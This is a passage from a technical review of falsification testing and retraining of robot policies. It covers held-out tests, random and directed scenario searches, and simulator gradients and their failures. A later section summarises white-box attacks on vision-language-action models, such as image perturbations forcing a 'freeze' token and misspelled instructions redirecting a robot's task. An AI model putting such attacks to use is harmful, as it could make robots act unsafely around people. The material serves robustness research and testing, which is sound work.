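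Tramèr and colleagues reported this kind of sharp local curvature in 2017 in networks trained on the one-step attack, and found that starting the attack with a small random step made it much stronger. Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, adds adversarial examples computed on other networks whose weights stay fixed. The network in training can't weaken these examples by bending its own loss, because it has no influence on them, but it also never trains on the attacks that suit its own weights. The resulting models won the first round of a 2017 competition in which attackers had no access to the weights. However, better black-box attacks later reduced their accuracy, and white-box attacks with many steps still defeated them.

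In 2020, Wong, Rice and Kolter made one-step training work by starting each attack from a random point. They reached 45% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 after six minutes of training. But the same procedure can fail suddenly, with accuracy under PGD dropping to nearly zero within about one pass through the training data while accuracy under the one-step attack rises. They called this catastrophic overfitting, and guarded against it by running PGD on a few training pictures during training and stopping when accuracy fell. A developer who measured only accuracy under the training attack would have seen some of the best results just after the model lost its robustness.

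It is less clear that robot retraining can teach a policy to misdirect a search in this way. The one-step attack runs at every training step, so the policy can be adjusted thousands of times in ways that divert the attack. Retraining on a stored list of scenarios doesn't allow this, because the scenarios stay the same however the policy changes. If a single round of retraining produced a score that misleads the search, that would be a side effect. The risk grows when engineers repeat the cycle until the search finds no failures, because this selects for policies the search cannot break.

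### Five tests of a retrained policy

An engineer can test a retrained policy π₁ in at least five ways, which the table lists from weakest to strongest.

| Test | Where the scenarios come from | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | The failures used in retraining | The retraining worked on those scenarios |
| Held-out failures | Failures of π₀ that the engineers kept out of retraining | The improvement extends to similar failures of π₀ |
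| Random scenarios | Independent draws from a fixed distribution | Failures are rare under that distribution |
| Fresh search, same method | The training search, run again on π₁ | This method finds no failure of π₁ within its budget |
| Adaptive search | A search designed around the retraining | Even a tester who knows how the engineers retrained π₁ finds no failure |

Replays and held-out failures show only whether π₁ still has the weaknesses of π₀. The other three tests can also expose failures that the retraining introduced.

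The order is not strict. Random testing can support a claim about the probability of failure, which a directed search can't, and a poor directed search can miss failures that random sampling finds.

### Replaying the training failures

Goel and colleagues retrained their plug-insertion policy twice, each time on the normal plug and one of the two deformed plugs that they later printed. In simulation, success rose from 25.0% to 87.8% on the first deformed plug and from 45.0% to 93.8% on the second. On the real arm, success with the printed plugs rose from 22.5% to 90% on the first and from 55% to 82.5% on the second. The retraining therefore worked for these two shapes, and the improvement didn't depend on a quirk of the simulator.

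Each of these gains was measured on a plug shape that the policy had trained on. The trials varied the positions of the plug and socket, but the search had looked for failures by varying the plug's shape. A second version of the policy, which receives a 3D scan of the scene, trained on five deformed plugs at once and improved from 31.3% to 81.3% on the same five. Goel and colleagues conclude that their method can improve robustness "without overfitting", but supporting that would require testing at least one deformed plug that the policy had not trained on. The simplest test would have been to try each retrained policy on the other one's plug, but they report no such trial.

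They also report no new search, although their search, which tries ten shapes in each of ten rounds, takes only half an hour to four hours on one graphics card.

The first repair also lowered success on the normal plug in simulation from 96% to 87.5%, which Goel and colleagues describe as preserved performance. With 128 trials per figure, a drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The second repair left success on the normal plug at 96%.

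Retraining can also create failures in scenarios that the old policy handled. In *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024) tested policies that play the video game Super Mario Bros. They searched each level for a sequence of actions that completes it, and recorded every point where the search had to back up after a fatal mistake. Each point became a test case, in which the policy takes over just before the danger and has to survive for a set number of steps. They then retrained the policy on successful play near the cases it had failed, and ran all the cases again.

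On the game's fourth level, the first round of retraining fixed most of the known failures, but the policy began to fail other cases and the overall failure rate rose. Replaying only the old failures would have shown an improvement. The second round fixed nearly everything, but one case still failed in three of five runs.

The third level showed a different weakness of fixed tests. After the first round, the policies passed almost all of its 31 cases but still scored poorly in the game, because they were dying at a point the suite didn't cover. Tappler and colleagues noticed this from the low scores and short games. They added successful play near that point to the training data, which raised the scores in the second round.

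### Failures held out from the old policy

Engineers can hold back some of the failures from retraining to test whether the policy has learned more than the individual training scenarios. However, this test favors the new policy because it uses only scenarios where the old one failed. If π₀ and π₁ each fail in 10% of Φ, in unrelated places, then π₁ fails in only 10% of the scenarios where π₀ failed. This looks like a 90% repair even though the two policies are equally unreliable.

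Zhao and colleagues ran the most informative held-out test among these studies, comparing three ways of finding hard scenarios. Randomization draws scenarios close to the default scene, CMA-ES maximizes the failure rate, and their own Q-DEG adds the reward for variety to CMA-ES. They ran each method against the original policy with the same budget and kept 20% of its scenarios for testing. For each method, they then retrained a separate copy of the policy on successful rollouts from the remaining scenarios, plus a tenth of the original training data. They tested every copy on every method's held-out scenarios.

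The table gives the success rates in percent for three base policies. The last three columns show the copies retrained on each method's scenarios. The "π0" in π0-FAST is part of a product name and is unrelated to the symbol π₀.

| Base policy | Test scenarios | Original | Randomization | CMA-ES | Q-DEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | Default | 96.80 | 68.60 | 82.60 | 89.60 |
| | Randomization | 29.15 | 39.40 | 37.79 | 48.73 |
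| | CMA-ES | 27.90 | 38.46 | 24.81 | 29.82 |
| | Q-DEG | 54.83 | 51.28 | 36.89 | 56.13 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Default | 96.20 | 94.80 | 86.70 | 93.80 |
| | Randomization | 56.25 | 82.29 | 68.75 | 78.13 |
| | CMA-ES | 45.75 | 52.52 | 48.27 | 75.79 |
| | Q-DEG | 47.19 | 50.77 | 55.61 | 69.13 |
| π0.5 | Default | 98.40 | 85.60 | 93.60 | 95.60 |
| | Randomization | 77.38 | 77.98 | 83.33 | 88.09 |
| | CMA-ES | 54.98 | 49.39 | 69.17 | 58.00 |
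| | Q-DEG | 38.03 | 61.82 | 70.45 | 81.81 |

The copies retrained with Q-DEG beat the originals on all nine sets of hard scenarios. The gains range from 1.3 points for π0-FAST on Q-DEG's own set to 43.8 points for π0.5.

Retraining on CMA-ES scenarios did much less for π0-FAST. On held-out CMA-ES scenarios, the retrained copy succeeded in 24.81% of rollouts, compared with 27.90% for the original. The three-point drop could be noise, but there is no sign of improvement. On Q-DEG's scenarios, the retrained copy did 18 points worse than the original. Zhao and colleagues think the narrower training sets made the policies overcommit to a few kinds of failure. This fits with CMA-ES's tendency to find many versions of the same few scenes.

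A team that used only CMA-ES and tested only on replays might have missed this. Even the usual held-out test can mislead if all its scenarios come from one method. The copy of OpenVLA-OFT retrained with randomization reached 82.29% on the randomization set, a gain of 26 points, but gained less than 7 points on the CMA-ES set and less than 4 on the Q-DEG set.

All nine retrained copies also did worse on the default tasks. Zhao and colleagues call these reductions slight, and most were under 13 points, but π0-FAST lost 28 points when retrained with randomization. With the default and hard sets weighted equally, two of the three retrained copies of π0-FAST had a lower average success rate than the original.

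Trials on a real arm suggest that retraining can move a failure instead of removing it. When the task was to grab the bowl next to the plate, the original policy often moved its gripper to an empty spot to the upper right of the bowl. The copy retrained with CMA-ES often ended up to the lower right. A test on the old policy's failures is poorly suited to finding such a shift, because it contains scenarios that provoked the old error. Zhao and colleagues ran no new search against the retrained copies, so the cross-table measures how well the copies handle the original policies' weaknesses but not how easily a search could find new ones.

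### Random scenarios

Dawson and colleagues avoid the bias toward the new policy by testing on 1,000 scenarios drawn at random. The draws don't depend on either policy's failures, so old and new failures count in proportion to how often they occur. In one experiment, the policy uses a depth camera to drive a small race car that has to overtake two others. Repair reduced its failure rate in simulation from 4.4% to 0.6%. With six failures in 1,000 draws, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.2% to 1.3%, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance. The six failures still show that the repaired policy is not robust over the whole of Φ.

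On a real car, the failure rate fell from 25% to 5%, which Dawson and colleagues describe as a fivefold improvement in safety. Each policy had only 20 trials, so the original failed five times and the retrained one once. Two equally safe policies would differ this much fairly often by chance. The original policy's 25% is also far above the 4.4% measured in simulation, so a failure rate from random testing in a simulator may not hold on the road.

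The failure rate also depends on the distribution of test scenarios. When Zhao and colleagues drew scenarios uniformly from the full range of every parameter, policies that were nearly perfect on the default scenes failed consistently. A tester can get almost any failure rate by choosing how far from the default to sample, so the tester has to fix the distribution before seeing the results.

Even with a sensible distribution, random testing can miss failures that a directed search finds easily. Clavière, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan (2019), in *Trajectory Tracking Control for Robotic Vehicles*, trained small neural networks to steer a simulated car or quadrotor along a set path. Each test set the vehicle's starting state, and the vehicle failed if it left a safe corridor around the path or didn't make progress along it. They tested ten quadrotor controllers from various stages of training,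 giving each search method 250 simulations. Random starting states produced no failures in any controller, while a search that also followed gradients found between 7 and 47 in each.

Both results can be correct. If starting states are drawn independently, 250 successes with no failures are good evidence that failures make up less than about 1.2% of starting states, but a directed search can still find dozens of failures within that small share. The random test therefore gave no useful evidence about the worst case for any of the ten controllers.

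### Searching again with the same method

A fresh search is meant to find the new policy's own weaknesses. In *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization*, Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta ran one on four standard simulated control tasks. They first used Bayesian optimization to find failures of a trained policy, then trained a helper policy to act correctly just before each failure. They adjusted the original policy toward the helper's actions in those situations and ran the same search on the adjusted policy for 200 rollouts.

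For comparison, they also trained two kinds of policy from scratch, one on the failures alone and one on both the failures and the original training data. The table shows how many failures the search found.

| Task | Original policy | Trained on failures only | Trained on failures and original data | Adjusted policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 174.4 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 80.1 | 102 | 0 | 89* |
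| Two-legged walking | 40.6 | 145 | 41 | 0 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 40.9 | 18 | 5 | 0 |

\* The paper's text gives no failures for any adjusted policy. The 89 in its table matches another entry in the same row, so it may be a copying error.

The figures for the original policies are averages over 20 searches. In two-legged walking, training on failures alone more than tripled the number of failures. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta attribute this to the policy forgetting what the original had learned, and note that some of the failures were new. A test limited to the old failures would have missed the new ones.

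The results for the adjusted policies are good evidence of real improvement, at least on the three tasks where the text and the table agree. A misleading score can send a search to the wrong part of Φ, but each rollout still shows whether the policy failed. On the pole-balancing task, the original policy failed in about 174 of 200 rollouts. If failures were still that common, the second search would have found many of them wherever it sampled. But a search can miss rare failures, and running the same optimizer over the same parameters a second time does little to reduce that risk.

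Some researchers run fresh searches throughout retraining. RADIUM, Dawson and colleagues' method, maintains a small group of candidate policies and a small group of failures. In each round it first adjusts the policies to the current failures, by roughly minimizing

(1/n) Σ max(0, J(π, φᵢ) − J*) + a penalty for moving away from π₀

The method then searches for new failures of the adjusted policies, favoring scenarios that are both likely and severe. Early rounds stay close to typical conditions, and later ones put more weight on severity. This is closer to adversarial training than a single round of retraining is, and it keeps the collection of failures up to date as the policies change.

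In Dawson and colleagues' experiments, RADIUM mostly did better than methods that train on a fixed set of random scenarios or alternate between repair and a search for the single worst case. RADIUM also looks for a variety of failures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of renewing them. They show a few of the new failures, including one on the real car that the repaired policy survives, but measure the final policies on random scenarios. They don't report how often a new search finds failures in a repaired policy.

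### Loops that stop when the search finds nothing

Clavière and colleagues used the search to decide when to stop training. Their loop trains a network to imitate a slow but reliable controller, then searches for starting states from which the network fails. It adds the reliable controller's actions in those situations to the training data and trains again. The loop ends when a search of fixed length finds no failure, or after 25 rounds if failures are still being found. In 44 of 50 cases it reached a search that found no failure, usually within five rounds.

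Each of the 44 final controllers passes the search, because the loop would have continued otherwise. The number 44 therefore measures how often the loop met its stopping rule. Clavière and colleagues did not test the final controllers separately, and they left proofs of the controllers' safety to future work.

Repetition makes the problem worse. Suppose every controller that the loop produces is flawed, and each search has a 10% chance of missing the flaw. A single search would wrongly pass a flawed controller 10% of the time. If the searches are independent, the chance that the loop accepts a flawed controller within K rounds is

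1 − 0.9^K

This is 41% after five rounds and 93% after 25. The searches may also share a blind spot, for instance if they all follow the same misleading gradients. The loop will then stop at the first controller whose failures all lie in that blind spot, and running the same search for longer may not help.

One of the car controllers shows how this could happen. The gradient-following search found no failures in 250 simulations, so a retraining loop that stopped when that search found nothing would have accepted the controller. Random starting states, which had found no failures on any of the quadrotors, found two on this car controller, and a coarse grid of starting states found one. On another car controller, random starts found 24 failures and the gradient-following search found 5. In classifier testing, too, it is a warning sign when random sampling finds errors that a gradient attack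 missed.

The engineers can reduce this risk by keeping at least one search out of the loop and running it only on the final policy. If they retrain on a failure it finds, that search becomes part of the loop and they need another test. The strongest final test is an adaptive search. None of these six studies ran one on its retrained policies. But even a simple search by a different method can be worthwhile. The random starts took 44 seconds on the car controller that passed the gradient-following search.

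## Gradients through a simulator

A gradient-based search was among those that missed failures in Clavière and colleagues' car controllers. Such a search needs the derivative of the score J with respect to the scenario φ. For an image classifier, computing the equivalent derivative takes one backward pass through the network. For a robot policy, the computation has to run backward through every step of the rollout, including the physics and, if the policy uses a camera, the rendering of each image. A simulator that allows this is called differentiable.

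One backward pass through the simulator gives the derivative for every parameter of the scenario at once. In one task from Dawson and colleagues, five drones fly through a wind field described by 1,280 numbers. A rollout took 0.033 seconds without the gradient and 0.054 seconds with it. Estimating the same gradient by changing the numbers one at a time would take more than 1,280 rollouts. But physics, rendering and the policy can all obfuscate the gradient, even if nobody has added a defense.

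### The chain rule over a rollout

Each step of a rollout consists of rendering, oₜ = R_φ(sₜ), a decision, aₜ = π(oₜ), and physics, sₜ₊₁ = f_φ(sₜ, aₜ). Let Dₜ be the derivative of sₜ with respect to φ, which measures how far the state at time t would move if the scenario changed slightly. The gradient of the score adds up the effects on all the states:

∇_φ J = Σₜ (∂J/∂sₜ) · Dₜ

Each Dₜ follows from the one before:

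Dₜ₊₁ = ∂f/∂φ + (∂f/∂s) · Dₜ + (∂f/∂a) · (∂π/∂o) · [(∂R/∂s) · Dₜ + ∂R/∂φ]

The term ∂f/∂φ is the scenario's direct effect on the physics, such as the push of the wind. The next term carries forward the displacement already built up. The rest is the policy's reaction, in which a change in the image changes the action, which changes the next state.

Dawson and colleagues omit ∂R/∂φ from this formula and set D₀ = 0. This simplified formula works for wind, but moving a bowl changes the starting state, so D₀ is not zero, and dimming a lamp changes the image directly. These simplifications need not affect their results, because software computes the actual derivatives from the simulator's code.

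Suppose a drone tries to stay on a line while a steady side wind moves it by φ at each step. The policy sees the drone's distance s from the line and moves it back by half that distance, so sₜ₊₁ = sₜ − 0.5sₜ + φ. The formula becomes

Dₜ₊₁ = 1 + Dₜ − 0.5Dₜ

With D₀ = 0, this gives D₁ = 1, D₂ = 1.5 and D₃ = 1.75. If the score is the distance from the line after three steps, raising the wind by 0.1 raises the score by 0.175. The gain per step is the total factor multiplying Dₜ, which here is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

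### Contact, occlusion and discretized actions

Contact can make gradients unreliable because it makes the outcome change abruptly. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a ball thrown at a wall. The ball either clears the wall or hits it, so the distance it travels jumps at the throw that only just clears the top. The derivative on either side of the jump doesn't reflect it.

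Even a simple bounce can give a gradient with the wrong sign. Paulus, Geist and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control*, describe a ball that moves toward the floor at constant speed and bounces back. If it starts 1 mm higher, it reaches the floor later, so at a fixed time after the bounce it is 1 mm lower. But the simulator checks for contact only at whole time steps, so a ball raised very slightly still reverses at the same step and ends up higher. The derivative of the final height with respect to the starting height is therefore +1 when it should be −1, and shorter time steps do not correct it.

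Many simulators avoid such abrupt reversals by treating contact as a stiff spring. Paulus and colleagues studied one of them, a differentiable version of the widely used MuJoCo. When they simulated throwing objects onto a hard surface at the default time step of 0.002 seconds, the gradient still fluctuated wildly. Shorter steps help but make the simulation much slower. However short the steps are, if one billiard ball misses another, the gradient of the second ball's final position with respect to the shot is exactly zero, so it provides no information about how to make them collide.

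Rendering is discontinuous wherever one object hides another. A pixel at the edge of a mug shows either the mug or the table behind it. When the mug moves slightly, most pixels stay the same and a few change color completely, so a pixel-by-pixel derivative can miss the movement of the edge. Dawson and colleagues call this the main difficulty in differentiating a renderer.

Some policies are also discontinuous. Many vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, choose each movement from a fixed list of tokens. A small change in the image changes the tokens' probabilities but usually not the choice, so ∂π/∂o is zero almost everywhere. The chain rule then loses the term for the policy's reaction to the image, and the gradient is computed as if the robot ignored its camera. A tester could treat this like a rounding step in a classifier defense,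 using the chosen movement in the rollout and the probability-weighted average movement in the backward pass.

### Policies that sample their actions

If a policy draws each action at random, a tester can average gradients over many rollouts, as attackers do against random classifier defenses. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, show why this can require too much computation for robots. They differentiated through rollouts of a simulated four-legged robot whose policy samples its actions. The loss averaged over several draws varied smoothly with the policy's weights, but the variance of the individual gradients grew exponentially with rollout length. The expected squared error of an average over K rollouts is this variance divided by K, so the number of rollouts needed can also grow exponentially.

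Averaging gradients over rollouts fails outright when the score has a jump. For example, a policy might push a box near the edge of a table with slightly random force, scoring 1 if the box falls and 0 if it does not. Starting the box closer to the edge makes a fall more likely, so the average score rises smoothly. But in any single rollout, a tiny change in position almost never changes the outcome, so the derivative is zero. The average gradient is therefore zero, even though the gradient of the average score is not. The two are equal only if the score is continuous.

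A simulator can replace the jump with a steep ramp, but then nearly all the information comes from a few rare rollouts. Suppose one rollout in a thousand lands on the ramp and has a derivative of 1,000, while the others have a derivative of zero. The true average is 1, but a batch of 100 rollouts has a 90% chance of containing only zeros. Suh and colleagues call this "empirical bias". It makes the common check of whether gradients agree unreliable, because a tester who sees 100 matching gradients would naturally trust them.

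### Long rollouts

The gains multiply over a rollout. If the drone's policy corrected only 5% of its error at each step, the gain would be 0.95, and after 200 steps the effect of an early gust would shrink to about 0.00004 of its original size. If the policy instead pushed the drone 5% further away at each step, the gain would be 1.05 and the effect would grow about 17,000 times.

An exploding gradient may be mathematically correct and still be useless to a search. A factor of 17,000 implies that moving an object by 1 mm will shift the outcome by 17 meters, which is impossible for a robot arm on a table. The gradient is accurate only for changes far smaller than 1 mm. A vanishing gradient is also correct if the robot recovers from small disturbances, but it doesn't show how the robot responds to large ones.

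Suh and colleagues tested this on a double pendulum, a chaotic system in which small differences grow quickly. They compared the simulator's gradient with an estimate based only on scores, made by adding random noise and observing which changes helped. As rollouts got longer, the simulator's gradient became noisier than the score-based estimate. They differentiated with respect to the pendulum's starting position, which a scenario could include. Most other studies of simulator gradients differentiate with respect to the policy's weights or actions, because their goal is training. Both calculations contain the same per-step gains, so the failures should carry over to scenario searches, though their size may differ.

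### Whether the gradients help in practice

How well a simulator's gradients work depends mainly on contact. When Suh and colleagues optimized the force with which one block pushes another, the simulator's gradients worked better than score-based estimates if the contact was modeled as a soft spring, but worse if the spring was 100 times stiffer. In a tennis-like task, a policy trained only on the simulator's gradients missed many balls.

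Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, reran these experiments and confirmed that gradients fail at jumps. They then trained two simulated walking robots, Hopper and Ant, with contacts 50 and 10 times stiffer than in earlier work. Simulator gradients alone did poorly on both. The best method combined the simulator's gradient g₁ with a score-based estimate g₀ at every time step:

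g = αg₁ + (1 − α)g₀, with α = V₀ / (V₀ + V₁)

V₀ and V₁ are the variances of the two estimates, and the estimate with the lower variance gets more weight. Another method, which also tries to detect empirical bias, did no better than weighting by variance alone. Onoda and colleagues conclude that noisy gradients were the main obstacle on these robots and that gradients that looked reliable but were wrong mattered little. This helps testers because they can see when gradients are noisy.

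The evidence closest to falsification comes from Dawson and colleagues' experiments with RADIUM. In tasks without cameras, methods that used gradients produced safer policies than those that did not. In tasks with cameras, plain gradient descent, which alternated between making the scenario harder and improving the policy, did no better than a search that learned from scores alone. Dawson and colleagues suggest that occlusion may have spoiled the renderer's gradients.

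Their explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not separate it from other possible causes. The comparison uses the failure rates of the repaired policies, and poor gradients could have harmed the repair as well as the search. The camera tasks also had only 4 to 30 scenario parameters, compared with 1,280 in the drone formation, and gradients are less of an advantage when there are few parameters to search.

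The methods also had unequal computing budgets. Each had the same number of rollouts, but computing gradients made a rollout at a road intersection take three times as long (6.65 seconds instead of 2.22) and a camera-guided drone flight more than four times as long. With equal time, the gradient-free methods would have done better than they did here.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest way to deal with a bad renderer gradient is to leave it out. Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues (2022), in *KING*, searched for movements of other cars that would make a self-driving car collide. They rendered images and ran the policy as usual, but computed gradients only through a simple model of how cars move. In the chain rule, this deletes the policy's reaction. They gave every method 180 seconds on each of 240 traffic scenarios:

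| Search | Scenarios with a collision | Seconds per iteration |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient through the cars' motion only | 82.5% | 1.90 |
| Gradient through motion, policy and renderer | 75.8% | 3.27 |
| CMA-ES | 68.3% | 1.40 |
| Random search | 66.7% | 1.38 |

Hanselmann and colleagues attribute the full gradient's worse result to the fact that it takes more computation. There was time for about 55 iterations per scenario with the full gradient and about 95 with the shortcut. The shortcut also works with an ordinary simulator whose camera images are not differentiable.

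This shortcut makes the gradient less accurate, though. In the drone example, deleting the reaction gives D₃ = 3 instead of 1.75. The direction is still right, but it could be wrong for a policy that overcorrects. If the search varies only the lighting, the whole effect passes through the image, so the shortcut gradient is zero.

Smoothing the contact restores useful gradients but changes the physics. In *Bundled Contact Gradients*, Aditya, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to run, jump, fight and dance in a simulator with adjustable contact stiffness, then moved the policies to MuJoCo. Policies trained with the softest contact fell in all 20 trials, and those trained with the stiffest contact fell in none. A falsification search in a softened simulator has the same problem, since it may find failures that wouldn't happen on a real floor and miss some that would.

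Paulus and colleagues keep the realistic physics in the rollout and smooth only the backward pass. They add small artificial forces between objects that do not touch, so that the gradient of a missed billiard shot points toward a collision. BPDA, an attack on classifiers, uses the same idea when it replaces a preprocessor only for computing gradients. Their method requires computing the forward physics twice. To stabilize gradients during hard contact, they automatically shorten the time step when the simulation becomes inaccurate. In their test with a bouncing cube, this reduced the gradient's error by several orders of magnitude with the same amount of computation.

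Another option is to average only where the gradient is fragile. Whenever a contact force exceeds 400 newtons, Aditya and colleagues make ten copies of the humanoid with slightly different positions and velocities, simulate them for two control steps and continue from their average. Ordinary gradient training stalled on stiff contact, but this version learned the motions with less than a tenth of the simulated experience that a standard gradient-free method needed. The technique requires continuous contact forces, because averaging generally can't recover the effect of a true jump in force. A tester who used it to search for failures would also have to rerun each one without averaging, because the original simulation never reached the averaged state.

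RADIUM tolerates some bad gradients by checking each step afterward. It proposes a new scenario by following the gradient and adding random noise, then runs the scenario. If the new scenario is less likely or less severe than the gradient predicted, the method will probably reject it and keep the old one. Dawson and colleagues credit this check for the better results of their gradient-based version on some of the camera tasks. If the gradient is zero, only the noise remains, and the search becomes an ordinary random walk. But each rejected step still uses a rollout, and a search with exploding gradients may reject nearly every step and make almost no progress.

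The last resort is to give up gradients. A score-based estimate gets noisier with longer rollouts and more action dimensions, but large derivatives don't make it worse. Giving up gradients may do little harm when the search covers only a few parameters, such as the bowl task's 25, but it could make searching over a wind field of 1,280 numbers impractical.

### White-box attacks on robot policies

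A tester can avoid the simulator's gradients by attacking one decision at a time. *When Alignment Fails* (2025), a study of attacks on vision-language-action models, defines white-box access as access to gradients through the vision encoder, the language encoder and the part that produces actions. *FreezeVLA* (2025) uses such gradients to alter an image so that the model outputs a "freeze" token whatever instruction it receives. The attack works by raising the token's probability, which changes smoothly, so the discretized actions do not block it.

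*Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) differentiates even less of the model, only the vision encoder and the layer connecting it to the language model. It looks for an image whose internal representation differs as much as possible from the original's. This avoids any masking in the later layers, but the attacker can't aim for a particular action.

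None of these three attacks differentiates through the physics, so contact and long rollouts cannot degrade their gradients. Unlike a scenario search, they change pixels within a perturbation bound, and the resulting image may not correspond to any arrangement of objects and lights in Φ. A model that withstands them may still drop the bowl in an ordinary scene.

A bad decision also matters only if the robot does not recover from it. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) argue that attacks on single decisions miss this long-run effect. They train an adversary to choose which parts of a legged robot's sensor readings to disturb, and found it did more damage than earlier attacks. (The "mask" in their title selects sensor readings and has nothing to do with gradient masking.)

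Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, make a similar point about written instructions. They looked for small edits, such as misspellings, that would make a robot put a bowl on a plate when told to put it on the stove. Testing an edit on stored images is misleading, they argue, because each action changes what the camera sees next. They give a bound on how far the robot's final state can be from the attacker's intended one:

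final distance ≤ L · Σₖ α^(K−1−k) · εₖ

Here εₖ is the error in decision k out of K, L measures how strongly actions affect the state, and α limits how much an error can grow from one decision to the next. If α is above 1, the earliest errors can matter most, for the same reason gradients explode. Puthumanaillam and colleagues therefore tested their edits in full rollouts and added the images from those rollouts to the search. The edits succeeded more than 90% of the time on seven of nine policies. The search ranks edits by the policy's actions and by what happens in the rollouts, so it needs no gradient through the physics.

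### Whether retraining can worsen the gradients

Retraining changes ∂π/∂o, the states the robot reaches and what it touches, so the gradients will change too. Research on classifiers has shown that training on a weak attack can make gradients useless, and the experiments above show that a simulator's gradients can fail without any retraining. Retraining a robot policy on found failures could plausibly make the gradients worse, but neither result establishes that it does.

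This could happen with the drone if retraining raises the policy's correction from 5% to 50% of the error at each step. The effect of a gust 200 steps before the end would fall from 0.00004 to about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, which 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero. The policy would be better at handling mild gusts, but if the motors have limited power, a strong gust could still blow the drone into a wall. A search that starts from a mild gust would no longer have a gradient to follow toward that crash. The old policy left a tiny gradient, which is enough for a search that uses only the sign. The change that improves the policy therefore also hides the remaining failure, unlike multiplying a classifier's logits, which removes the gradient without fixing anything.

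Hanselmann and colleagues expect gradients through the policy and renderer to become more important as a driving policy becomes more robust. If so, their shortcut would work less well after retraining. Their results for a retrained policy come from fixed scenarios, so they do not test this. Retraining on a mixture of ordinary driving and the failures they had found reduced the collision rate in held-out scenarios from 100% to 28.6%, while extra training on ordinary driving alone reduced it to 57.1%. The other cars in these scenarios repeated recorded movements, so a slight change in driving style could be enough to avoid them.

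The parallel with classifiers is closest when engineers retrain a policy against gradient attacks. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) retrains a vision encoder this way, running several attack steps before each update and periodically restarting the attack from a random pattern. If the training attack is too weak, the encoder could learn to mask its gradients, as a classifier does.

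Engineers can check for this by computing the gradient for π₀ and π₁ in the same scenarios, then moving each parameter slightly up and down and comparing the measured change in score with the predicted one. For the bowl task's 25 parameters, this takes 50 rollouts per policy and scenario, with the random draws held fixed. If the gradient matched the measurements for π₀ but not for π₁, that would show that retraining had damaged the gradient. If both the gradient and the measured changes are zero, engineers cannot tell whether the region is safe or just flat and next to a failure. They then need to try larger changes or a search that does not use gradients.

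## Searches that see only a score

Most searches over robot scenarios use no gradients, so gradient masking in the strict sense does not affect them. CMA-ES, for example, uses only the ranking of the scores, so multiplying every score by 100 would not change its search. The same scaling of a classifier's logits can stop PGD completely.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) concludes that attacks using only scores, or only the predicted label, can match or beat gradient attacks when a defense masks gradients. In one defense it examines, each layer of the network passes on only its largest values. A tiny change to the picture changes which values are largest, so the loss consists of small plateaus with jumps between them, and the gradient on one plateau gives no information about the next. The developers reported 50.0% accuracy under attack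 when they combined this defense with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues reduced that accuracy to 0.16% by estimating the slope over a wider area, using 20,000 random perturbations at each step.

A score-based search still needs scores that rise as scenarios get closer to failure. It has no direction if nearly all scenarios score the same, and it goes the wrong way if the highest scores belong to scenarios that aren't close to failure.

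### Tied scores

Four rollouts of one scenario can produce zero to four successes, so the measured success rate can take only five values. Zhao and colleagues note that CMA-ES then receives "sparse and frequently tied feedback".

Retraining makes ties more common. Suppose π₀ succeeds in half of its rollouts in every scenario and π₁ succeeds in 99%. All four rollouts succeed in about 6% of scenarios for π₀ but in 96% for π₁, and 72% of π₁'s batches of eight scenarios contain no failure. The scores in such a batch are all tied, so CMA-ES moves at random and the cross-entropy method picks its elites at random. Bayesian optimization tries the scenario where its model's uncertainty is highest, which spreads the search over Φ without directing it toward failures.

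The search is then a form of random sampling. If failures fill 0.1% of Φ, 800 independent random scenarios miss them all with probability 0.999⁸⁰⁰, or about 45%. Reducing that to 5% takes about 3,000 scenarios, or 12,000 rollouts at four per scenario. If the policy fails every time in a failure scenario, it is better to run each scenario once. The 3,200 rollouts spent on 800 scenarios would then cover 3,200 scenarios and miss every failure only about 4% of the time. CMA-ES without a useful ranking may do worse than random sampling over Φ, because Zhao and colleagues start it close to the default scene, where policies rarely fail.

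A finer score can improve these odds greatly. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test on a simulated car that must stay below a speed of 120 for 20 seconds. The score depends on the car's top speed, so a run that reaches 115 ranks above one that reaches 90, even though both pass. Random sampling found no violation in ten searches of 1,500 simulations each. Part-X, which fits a statistical model to the scores and divides the inputs into regions, found one in all ten searches, after 31 simulations on average. It estimated that violations fill at most 0.06% of the input space. Two other tools that use scores, ARIsTEO and ATheNA, found none, so a finer score helps only if the optimizer uses it well.

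For the bowl task, a tester could score how far the bowl ends up from its target, or how long the robot takes. With the second score, a slow success would rank above a quick one, so a search could move toward slower successes and might eventually reach a failure.

Zhao and colleagues keep the success rate but change the feedback that CMA-ES receives. They sort scenarios into 10,000 cells according to the policy's internal activations at the start of a rollout. Each cell has a threshold t, which starts at zero, and CMA-ES receives J − t instead of J. Whenever a scenario scores above the threshold, t moves a tenth of the way toward that score. If the first three scenarios in a cell all score 0.5, their feedback is 0.5, 0.45 and 0.405. Scenarios that fail equally often can therefore get different feedback, and the search favors cells with few known failures.

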